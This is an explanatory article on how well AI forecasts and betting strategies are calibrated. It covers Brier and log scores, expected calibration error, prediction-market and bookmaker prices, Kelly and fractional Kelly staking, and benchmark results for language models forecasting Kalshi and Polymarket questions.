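# Calibration of AI Systems in Forecasting and Betting, and the Effect of Human Override

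## What calibration is and how probability forecasts are scored

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome is not yet known, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and bookmakers' odds imply them. More recently, researchers and companies have begun using large language models to forecast elections, football matches and prices, and some also bet on the results. A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text.

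Calibration is how well the forecast probabilities match how often the events happen. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to the outcomes overall, and profit is the money someone makes from them. A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing, or be more accurate than nearly everyone and still lose money betting against a slightly better market. Often a person can also change the AI system's forecast before it is used in a decision, which may make it better or worse.

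Developers publish little about their models' calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, events it gives 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on for every probability it uses. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If someone gives an event a 90% probability and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good, and only a run of such misses can show otherwise.

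Analysts usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They take forecasts on resolved questions (those with known outcomes) and sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. They then plot each bin as a point, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the points lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

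An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. For example, events given a 90% chance might happen 70% of the time, and events given a 10% chance might happen 30% of the time. The points then form a line flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 50%, which makes the line steeper than the diagonal. If every point lies below the diagonal, the forecaster has a different fault, which is giving probabilities that are too high across the whole range.

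### The Brier score and the log score

A diagram does not rank forecasters, so researchers also compute a single number. The most common is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) note in *ForecastBench* that always forecasting 50% gives a score of exactly 0.25, which represents an uninformed forecast.

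Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of 100 events and 70 of them happen. The 70 hits cost (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the 30 misses cost 0.81 each, which averages to 0.25. Had the forecaster said 70% every time, the hits would have cost 0.09 and the misses 0.49, for an average of 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.7. This is no accident. If events happen with frequency q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

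(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast p does not affect the term q(1 − q), and the squared gap is zero only when p equals q. So a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report the probability they believe. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The log score is another. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, usually with the sign reversed so that lower is again better:

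Log score = −(1/N) Σ [oᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − oᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

In the same example, each hit scores −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and each miss scores −ln 0.1 = 2.303, for an average of 0.765. The forecaster who says 70% averages 0.611. The table gives both scores for several constant forecasts of these 100 events.

| Probability stated every time | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
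| 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 99% | 0.294 | 1.389 |
| 100% | 0.300 | infinite |

The forecaster who says 90% does as well as someone who says 50% under the Brier score, but worse under the log score, which gives an infinite penalty for a single miss at a stated 100%. The log score therefore better reflects what happens to gamblers who stake more as their confidence rises, including those who bet the Kelly stake. This is the share of a bankroll that maximises its expected logarithmic growth if the bettor's probability is right.

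Plain accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no calls, captures none of this. Every forecaster in the table from 70% to 100% is right 70 times out of 100. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, class this measure as proper only in a weak sense, because it depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls.

### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

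A Brier score of 0.20 may come from a well-calibrated forecaster facing hard questions or from a badly calibrated one facing easy questions. An identity that goes back to Allan Murphy's work in 1973 separates the two. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and for group k write nₖ for the number of forecasts, pₖ for the probability and fₖ for the share of events that happened. With f as the share over all N events, known as the base rate,

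Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first sum is miscalibration, the squared distance of the points on the reliability diagram from the diagonal. The second sum, which is subtracted, is discrimination. It grows as the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The last term, f(1 − f), is the uncertainty of the events themselves. It is largest when half of them happen, and it is the same for every forecaster who answers the same questions. In the example of the 100 events, the score splits into 0.04 − 0 + 0.21. Discrimination is zero because the forecaster gave every event the same probability.

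Murphy's identity is exact only when forecasts take a limited set of values. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this limitation by fitting a curve of observed frequency that never falls as the forecast rises. They then measure how much the score would improve if each forecast were replaced by its value on the curve. Their method works for any proper scoring rule, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) applies it to the log score of solar flare forecasts.

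On 86 days in 2016, the European weather centre's forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, scored 0.266, which Dimitriadis and colleagues split into 0.066 for miscalibration, minus 0.044 for discrimination, plus 0.244 for uncertainty. Forecasting the local base rate every day would have scored 0.244, a lower and therefore better score than that of one of the best weather models in the world. The model did distinguish wetter days from drier ones, and with its probabilities corrected it would have scored about 0.200. That figure overstates its skill, though, because the correction was fitted to the same days it was scored on.

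Language models can have the opposite problem, with little miscalibration but also little knowledge of which events will happen. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, without access to news, on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, on questions resolved after its training data ended, the split was 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. Miscalibration adds only 0.012, so correcting it perfectly would lower the score only to about 0.181.

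The constant base-rate forecast scored 0.216 in that test. Such a forecast is perfectly calibrated by construction: if 30% of all events happen and the forecaster always says 30%, the single point on its diagram lies on the diagonal. It is also useless for choosing between one question and another, and a bettor could not use it to find a mispriced contract. (It has a small unfair advantage as a yardstick, too, since Li and colleagues computed the base rate from the outcomes, which no one knows beforehand.)

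Some papers measure discrimination directly with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly picked event that did not happen. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the forecasts, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged, however badly calibrated the new forecasts are.

### Expected calibration error and its weaknesses

Many studies of language models report calibration as expected calibration error, or ECE. It uses the bins of the reliability diagram and averages the vertical gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

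ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |fₖ − p̄ₖ|

where p̄ₖ is the average forecast in bin k. For the forecaster who says 90% when 70% of events happen, it is 0.20.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model can push it towards zero by always stating the overall rate. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) also warns that a lower ECE need not mean a lower Brier score. Suppose half of a set of events happen. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. A more useful forecaster, who says 90% for every event that happens and 10% for every event that does not, has a worse ECE of 0.10 but a better Brier score of 0.01.

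The number of bins also matters. Suppose that events forecast at 62% happen 72% of the time, and an equal number forecast at 68% happen 58% of the time. If a single bin covers 60% to 70%, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, given unlimited data, binning can only reduce the apparent error. Narrow bins avoid this cancelling but hold few forecasts each, so the observed frequencies depend largely on chance. For the Niamey rain data, Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram of one forecast with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three versions differed drastically.

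Small samples inflate ECE because it averages absolute gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out. If 200 forecasts are spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin holds about 13. If the events in one bin truly have a 70% chance, the observed share will miss 70% by about ten percentage points on average by chance. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with 200 forecasts and 15 bins, and repeatedly got large ECE values. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Using bins that each hold the same number of forecasts reduces it. With a few hundred questions, a difference of two or three points in ECE between good forecasters is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

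### "Probability of yes" and "confidence in the answer"

A forecast on a yes-or-no question can be recorded in two ways. A model that gives an event a 20% chance can report a 20% probability of yes or answer "no" with 80% confidence. A diagram of the probability of yes runs from 0 to 100% and compares that probability with how often the answer was yes. A diagram of confidence in the chosen answer normally starts at 50% and compares confidence with how often the model was right, so any point below the diagonal on this second diagram means overconfidence.

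Converting probabilities of yes into confidence in the likelier answer loses information. For example, a forecaster might overestimate the probability of yes, so that events given an 80% chance happen 70% of the time and events given a 20% chance happen 10% of the time. Both points lie below the diagonal on the yes diagram. Measured by confidence, the forecaster is 80% sure in both groups, but right 70% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. If the groups are the same size, the forecaster is right 80% of the time overall and appears well calibrated.

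Mixing the two conventions does more damage. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2-XHigh, OpenAI's model with extended reasoning, answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once. It had evidently reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave, but the scoring treated those numbers as probabilities of "yes", so a confident and correct "no" counted as a terrible forecast.

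The resulting ECE of 0.395 is the difference between the model's average number, about 80%, and the share of questions that resolved yes, about 40%. If the numbers are instead read as the model's confidence in its answers, they average 80.1%, and 65.3% of the answers were correct. The model is still overconfident on this reading, but the gap is much smaller, about 15 points. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction and got an ECE of 0.120, while the other three models show the same mismatch as GPT-5.2-XHigh to varying degrees. Because the comparison partly measures how each model read the prompt, these figures cannot support Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning worsens calibration.

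### Prediction markets and bookmaker odds

Researchers often compare a forecast with a market price to judge whether the forecast adds anything. On a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events with one another. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) describes the contracts on Polymarket, each of which pays one dollar if its stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone who bought "yes" on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election at 8 cents gained 92 cents, and would have lost the 8 cents had Trump lost.

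If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 8 cents, a trader who believes the event has a 12% chance will want to buy, since the contract is worth 12 cents on average if that belief is right. The 4-cent gap is the trader's edge. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so observers read the price where trading settles as the market's probability.

A market price is only an approximate guide to an event's probability. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a result by the economist Charles Manski that prices do not determine traders' average belief when beliefs or attitudes to risk differ. Betting markets also have a long-observed favourite–longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less than bets on likely ones. In 588 million Polymarket trades, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10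 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar and purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. For an 8-cent contract, a loss of that size would mean that the event happens about 6.5% of the time, so a price only 1.5 percentage points too high can produce a large percentage loss.

The margin of error around the 19.3-cent loss includes zero, and the result depends on how the contracts are weighted. The loss was 6.3 cents with equal weight for each contract, but buyers of longshots gained 4.1 cents with equal weight for each event (so that an election with many candidates counts once). Calibration can also depend on timing. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that across 23 million trades on Kalshi's sports contracts, prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life and much less so close to its expiry.

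Bookmakers set their own prices and build in a margin. Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet pays back per unit staked, including the stake, so odds of 2.00 double the money. The inverse of the odds is the probability at which the bet would break even. If the odds for the three possible results of a football match are 2.00, 3.50 and 4.00, the inverses are 50.0%, 28.6% and 25.0%. They sum to 103.6%, and the 3.6 points above 100% are the margin. The simplest way to remove it is to divide each inverse by the sum.

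| Outcome | Decimal odds | Inverse | Divided by the sum | Power method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 2.00 | 50.0% | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| Draw | 3.50 | 28.6% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| Away win | 4.00 | 25.0% | 24.1% | 23.8% |

Dividing by the sum assumes that bettors lose the same share of their stake on every outcome, here about 3.4%. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, object that this contradicts the favourite–longshot bias. The power method in the last column raises all the inverse odds to the same power, chosen so that they sum to 100%, which lowers longshots by a larger proportion. Shin's method estimates how many bettors have inside information. Goto and colleagues propose lowering each inverse by the same number of standard errors, and in 90,014 football matches their method beat the older ones for most of the five bookmakers.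 In this example, the two methods in the table differ by half a percentage point on the home-win probability, which is enough to create or erase a small apparent edge.

A football match has three possible outcomes, so its Brier score usually adds up the squared errors on all three. A forecast of one third for each outcome scores 0.667, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reports 0.497 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview over 104 matches and 0.498 for the bookmakers' closing odds without the margin. Both are better than the one-third forecast, although scores near 0.5 would be very poor on yes-or-no questions.

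### How a language model produces a probability

The simplest method is to ask the model to include a probability in its answer, such as "65%", and take that number as the forecast. This works with any model, but the numbers are coarse. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in answers to quiz and mathematics questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For every model, the three most common values made up at least 78% of the replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. These questions had known answers, so the figures may not carry over to forecasts of future events. But a habit of using round numbers would matter when forecasting rare events, where 2% and 5% are very different claims.

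A second source is the probability that a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one. A researcher can read off the probability of "yes" as against "no". Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) note in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that several commercial interfaces do not return these values. They also tried a hybrid, weighting the digits of the stated number by their token probabilities. On text-classification tasks, this increased the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630 but barely improved calibration, with ECE falling only from 0.235 to 0.234.

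Token probabilities can disagree with the numbers a model states, and what they measure depends on which tokens are used. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses both a stated rating from 1 to 10 and the average probability of all the tokens in the answer. That average also reflects how predictable the wording is, so it is only a rough estimate of the event's probability.

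Researchers can also run the model several times, since its output varies, and either count how often it answers "yes" or average the probabilities it states. The averaged forecast's Brier score is never worse than the mean of the individual runs' scores. If two runs give 60% and 90% to an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.085, while the averaged forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The difference equals the variance of the two probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves the same guarantee for the log score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) finds that taking the median, or dropping the extreme runs before averaging, does about as well.

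The guarantee is relative to a typical run, so the best single run may still beat the average. Averaging also helps little when the forecasts are similar. When *LLM-SoccerArena* pooled seven different models, the Brier score was only 0.0047 better than the average member's. The guarantee does not cover calibration either. Averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle, which helps when the separate runs are overconfident but can make the result underconfident when they are already well calibrated.

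## Why a good forecast can still lose money: the theory of betting on probabilities

A bettor who finds an underpriced contract can still lose money by staking too much on it. The standard rule for sizing stakes comes from John Kelly of Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while the bookmaker still offers the old odds. If noise on the wire makes some of the tips wrong, staking everything on each tip gives the highest expected wealth, but a gambler who keeps doing so will eventually go broke. Kelly instead looked for the share of the bankroll to stake that makes the money grow fastest over many bets.

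### The Kelly stake

Take a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and costs q, which from here on stands for the market price. The bettor gives the event a probability p, higher than q, and spends a share f of the bankroll. That buys f/q contracts for each dollar of bankroll. If the event happens, the dollar becomes 1 − f + f/q, and if it does not, 1 − f is left. Gains and losses multiply over a series of bets, so the long-run result depends on the average logarithm of these two amounts:

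p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the Kelly stake:

f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

If p is lower than q, the bettor buys "no" at a price of 1 − q and stakes a fraction (q − p)/q of their wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that, whether p is above or below q, each dollar of the bettor's wealth becomes p/q dollars if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) dollars if it does not.

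Kelly reached the same result another way. When the odds include no margin, the gambler can spread the whole bankroll over the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, without looking at the odds. A share p spent on "yes" buys p/q contracts, and the remaining 1 − p spent on "no" buys (1 − p)/(1 − q). One "yes" and one "no" together always pay 1, so each pair is equivalent to cash, and only the surplus contracts on one side are a bet.

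The argument assumes that the gambler reinvests the winnings. Kelly noted that a gambler who is allowed to bet one dollar a week, but not to reinvest the winnings, should choose the bet with the highest expected profit. Growth is a different goal from expected profit, and a forecast can be good enough for one but not the other.

### Growth depends on who is closer to the truth

Let t be the event's true probability. The Kelly bettor's average log growth per bet is then

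t ln(p/q) + (1 − t) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

To see what this measures, define the divergence of a stated probability x from the truth as

D(t‖x) = t ln(t/x) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − x))

It is zero when x equals t and grows as x moves away. It is also the expected amount by which the log score worsens when a forecaster says x instead of t. Writing the growth in these terms gives

growth = D(t‖q) − D(t‖p)

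The bankroll therefore grows if the bettor's probability is closer to the truth than the market's, and shrinks if it is further away. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to motivate a test in which AI agents bet on a season of English football. Every agent lost money on average.

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a version of the identity also holds for actual results. The logarithm of the ratio of the bettor's final bankroll to the starting one equals the market's total log score minus the bettor's. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, points out that Bayes' theorem also multiplies a forecaster's credibility by p/q after an event happens. The bankroll therefore measures how strongly the results so far favour the bettor over the market.

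A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still lose money, although Grady and colleagues describe the bettor's advantage as "superior calibration". Suppose that half the contracts on a market cost 30 cents and the other half 70 cents, and that these prices are exactly right. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, since half of all the events happen. But this forecaster stakes 29% of the bankroll on whichever side costs 30 cents, and the bankroll shrinks by an average of about 8% per bet in log terms. The forecaster loses because the market prices are equally well calibrated but have much better discrimination, meaning that they separate likely events from unlikely ones.

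### How overconfidence leads to overbetting

A bettor can be right about the direction of an edge but wrong about its size. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and its true probability of paying out is 55%, but the bettor believes it is 70%. The Kelly stake based on that belief is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 40% of the bankroll. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1.4, and a loss multiplies it by 0.6.

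Each bet has an expected gain of 4% of the bankroll (0.55 × 1.4 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 1.04). But the average log growth is 0.55 ln 1.4 + 0.45 ln 0.6 = −0.045, a loss of about 4.5% per bet. In the identity, the market's divergence from the truth is 0.005 and the bettor's is 0.050.

After 100 such bets, the expected bankroll is about 50 times the starting bankroll, because a few very lucky runs end with enormous sums. But the median bettor wins 55 bets, loses 45 and has 1.1% of the starting bankroll left. A bettor needs at least 61 wins to finish ahead, which happens about 13% of the time.

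A bettor who correctly put the probability at 55% would stake 10% of the bankroll and grow it by 0.5% per bet. The table shows the results of other stakes on the same contract.

| Stake | Belief that leads to it | Expected return per bet | Log growth per bet | Starting bankroll of 100 after 55 wins and 45 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | +0.5% | +0.38% | 146 |
| 10% | 55% | +1.0% | +0.50% | 165 |
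| 20% | 60% | +2.0% | −0.01% | 99 |
| 30% | 65% | +3.0% | −1.62% | 20 |
| 40% | 70% | +4.0% | −4.48% | 1.1 |

The expected return keeps rising with the stake, while growth peaks at 10% and then falls. Staking half the best amount keeps three quarters of the growth, but staking double removes all of it. A bettor who uses the Kelly stake is therefore much safer understating an edge than overstating it by the same factor. In this example, an overestimate of only five percentage points cancels all the growth from a real five-point edge.

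This is hard to see in a short record, because even the bettor with the correct belief and the best stake is behind after 100 bets about 31% of the time.

### Fractional Kelly

Many bettors stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes this as equivalent to setting part of the bankroll aside as cash. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) presents a trading agent that stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probability is only an estimate. Grady and colleagues recount that Bill Benter, who built a computer-based system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, also staked a fraction of the Kelly amount to guard against estimation error.

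Beygelzimer and colleagues give the practice a more exact meaning. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount with the belief

λp + (1 − λ)q

which is a weighted average of the bettor's probability and the market price. For the overconfident bettor above, half Kelly means acting on 60%, the midpoint between 70% and 50%. The stake falls to 20% and growth is roughly zero. Quarter Kelly means acting on 55%, which happens to be exactly right.

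So the choice of fraction depends on how much the bettor knows that the market does not. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest treating each probability as if it were based on a number of past observations. If the bettor's estimate is based on 20 observations and the market's on 60, the fraction should be 20/(20 + 60), or one quarter. They also note that among fully rational traders the fraction should be zero, because the price would already reflect everything any of them knows.

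Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake can make money even when the forecasts are less accurate than the odds. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues, 2021) compared staking rules on three sports, tuning each rule on a separate set of matches before testing it. In basketball and football, the models were less accurate than the bookmaker. Full Kelly reduced the bankroll to under 0.01% of its starting value in all 1,000 simulated runs for each sport. Fractional Kelly never lost that much, and the median bankroll grew to 2.4 times its starting size in basketball and 10 times in football.

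This is possible because a blend of two imperfect probabilities can be more accurate than either, as with the 70% belief and the 50% price. The size of the gains is somewhat uncertain because the 1,000 runs were far from independent. Each run reshuffled the same test matches and dropped a tenth of them. A smaller stake also only slows the losses of a bettor who is on the wrong side of the price, as would happen in the example if the true probability were 45%.

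### Accuracy and expected profit

Fractional Kelly does not settle whether a forecaster who beats the market on some score can be sure of a profit. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) answer this question for expected profit. They assume only that the forecast has a better expected score than the market price under some proper scoring rule, not that it is correct, and they look for a way of betting that has a positive expected profit in every such case.

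For a single yes-or-no contract and the Brier score, the answer is to buy 2(p − q) contracts, so that the position is proportional to the gap between forecast and price. (A negative number means buying "no".) If o is the outcome, 1 or 0, the profit is

2(p − q)(o − q) = [(o − q)² − (o − p)²] + (p − q)²

as multiplying out both sides confirms. The square brackets contain the score gap, the amount by which the forecaster's squared error is smaller than the market's. The last term is the squared distance between forecast and price.

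The general proof follows the same lines. Every proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex curve, in the sense that the score of a forecast p (with higher now better) is the height, at the actual outcome, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. Draw one such line at the forecast and another at the price. Directly above q, the market's line touches the curve, and the forecaster's line lies below it by some distance D, because a convex curve never dips below its tangents. Moving from q to the outcome o changes the gap between the lines by the difference in their slopes times (o − q). That is exactly the profit from buying, at price q, a number of contracts equal to the difference in slopes. The score gap is therefore the profit minus D, or, rearranged,

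profit = score gap + divergence from the market − liquidity loss

Real markets add a liquidity loss, because a bettor who places a large order uses up the cheapest offers and pays more for the rest. Gu and colleagues call the strategy proper betting. The same argument works with more than two outcomes.

The divergence is never negative. If it is at least as large as the liquidity loss, a forecaster who beats the market's score has a positive expected profit. Some older prediction markets used an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula. In those markets, the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel exactly, so the profit equals the score gap. Kalshi and Polymarket match the offers of buyers and sellers, so the two terms can differ.

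A forecaster with a worse score than the market can also profit if the divergence is large enough. For example, the overconfident bettor believes 70% when the price is 50% and the truth is 55%. The expected Brier score is 0.27 for the bettor and 0.25 for the market, so the score gap is −0.02. The divergence is 0.04, and adding the two gives an expected profit of 0.02 from buying 0.4 contracts. A bettor whose stakes do not depend on the bankroll therefore profits on average from the same forecast that ruins a Kelly bettor.

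Gu and colleagues also prove that proper betting is essentially the only strategy with this guarantee. The exceptions are variations that scale all positions up or down, add one contract on every outcome (which together cost 1 and always pay 1), or differ only in ways that vanish as the forecast approaches the price. Any other strategy loses money in expectation for some combination of forecast, price and truth in which the forecaster has the better score.

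For a single yes-or-no contract, this uniqueness result is nearly trivial. If the forecast has a better expected score than the price, the true probability must lie on the forecast's side of the price, so buying any amount on that side is profitable on average. Sizes matter once a forecaster bets on several events and beats the market only on average. Suppose five contracts each cost 50 cents. On one, the forecast and the true probability are both 60%. On the other four, the forecast is 52% and the true probability is 47%. The forecaster has a better average Brier score than the market, but buying one of each contract has an expected loss of 2 cents, because the first gains 10 cents on average and the other four lose 3 cents each. Buying each contract in proportion to the gap between its forecast and its price makes an expected profit.

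### Three examples from the theorem's authors

Gu and colleagues illustrate the weak link between accuracy and profit with three invented cases. The first two involve events with three possible outcomes.

| Case | Probability | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 1 | Market price | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | Truth | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | Forecast | 61% | 39% | 0% |
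| 2 | Market price | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 2 | Truth | 5% | 10% | 85% |

In case 1, both the forecaster and the market are badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly closer to the truth under the Brier score, with a squared distance of 0.918 against the market's 0.980. A Kelly bettor, who spreads the bankroll in proportion to the forecast, gets back 72 cents per dollar on average. Most of the loss comes from outcome C, which the forecaster gives an even lower probability than the market does. By contrast, proper betting based on the Brier score has a positive expected profit.

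Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to Kelly's assumption that the forecast is true. That is fair, but the choice of score matters just as much. This forecaster is much worse than the market under the log score, so the growth identity already implies a loss. In a market without costs, a Kelly bettor who beats the market on the log score always has a positive expected profit, because the logarithm of the average return is never below the average logarithm of the return. The example shows that a Brier advantage alone does not justify Kelly stakes.

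In case 2, the forecaster again has the better Brier score and bets only on A, the outcome with the largest gap, where the forecast is 51 points above the price. But A costs 10 cents and pays only 5 on average, so the expected loss is half the stake. The disagreement worth betting on was over B, which had a 10% chance but was priced at 89 cents.

In the third case, the forecaster says 90%, the price is 50% and the true probability is 60%. The market is 10 points off and the forecaster 30, yet each "yes" contract bought at 50 cents earns 10 cents on average. But Kelly staking based on the 90% forecast would put 80% of the bankroll on each bet, and the bankroll would typically shrink by about a quarter per bet.

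### Costs, correlated bets and the choice of what to bet on

Gu and colleagues' guarantee covers only expected profit, and they leave risk for future work. Kelly's rule accounts for risk, but Uhrín and colleagues call its assumptions unrealistic because the bettor must know the true probabilities and face the same bet endlessly. Both theories also need changes before they fit a real market.

Trading costs are the simplest to include. Markets usually have one price for buyers and a lower one for sellers, and many charge fees. Gu and colleagues extend their theorem by adding a range around the price where the forecaster does not bet, because the edge is too small to cover the difference between the two prices. Small costs reduce growth by a large share because growth rises roughly with the square of the edge. In the running example, a cost of 2 cents on a 50-cent contract cuts the edge from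 5 cents to 3, and the best possible growth falls from 0.50% to 0.18% per bet.

Racetracks take far more. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on Japanese horse races, where the track keeps about 20% of the money staked. The strongest models' forecasts beat a statistical baseline trained on 20,730 races, but every model lost money on average. The closing odds were also more accurate than any of the models, so the track's cut was not the only obstacle.

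Correlation between bets does not affect expected profit, because expectations add up, but it greatly affects growth. Suppose the bettor with the correct 55% belief finds two contracts that always pay out together, such as two versions of the same election question, and stakes 10% on each. Together they amount to a single 20% bet, which eliminates the growth. With four such contracts, the bettor is in the same position as the overconfident one who stakes 40%. Beuoy gives a formula for the Kelly stake of someone who already holds a bet on the same outcome, and here it correctly gives zero for the second contract. Partly related events, such as the results in neighbouring states, are harder because the bettor must also estimate how closely they move together.

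The hardest problem to correct is selection. People bet where their forecast differs most from the price, and those are disproportionately the cases where the forecast is wrong. For example, the forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated over all questions, but buys "yes" only at 30 cents and wins only 30% of those bets. A good reliability diagram for all of a model's forecasts therefore does not show that the model is calibrated on the bets it would choose.

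Xie and colleagues found this effect in practice when they compared nine models on the bets that the Kelly rule selected. All nine overestimated how often those bets would win. The models had not seen the odds when they made their forecasts, which probably made the problem worse, since they could not account for information that the market might have and they lacked. Kelly staking adds to the harm because, at any given price, it puts the most money on the forecasts that differ most from the market's.

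## Tests on questions whose answers are already known

The direct way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, which can take months or years. Most researchers use a backtest instead. They give the model questions that have already resolved, ask it to forecast as if the outcome were still open, and score the answers at once. This makes it practical to test thousands of questions, but it works only if the model has not learned the outcomes from training data or a web search.

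### Forecasting from memory

In KalshiBench, described earlier, Nel tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that closed in October and November 2025. Nel gave the models no search tools and told them to be calibrated. They answered 64% to 69% of the questions correctly, while always answering "no" would have scored 60%. With 300 questions, chance alone typically moves a model's accuracy by about three points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

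The published ECE values (last column below) are unreliable because of the mix-up between confidence and the probability of "yes". But Nel also reports figures that avoid most of this problem. These figures evidently measure confidence by how far a number is from 50%, so a model that answers "no" counts as 90% confident whether it writes 10 or 90.

| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap in points | Wrong when over 90% confident | Published ECE |
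|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 20.8% | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 14.7% | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 31.1% | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 27.7% | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% | 0.297 |

All five models are overconfident on this measure, though Claude Opus 4.5 is only slightly so. GPT-5.2-XHigh is no longer the worst. When their confidence exceeded 90%, the models were wrong 25% of the time on average (Nel's summary gives 27%). A calibrated forecaster would be wrong less than 10% of the time.

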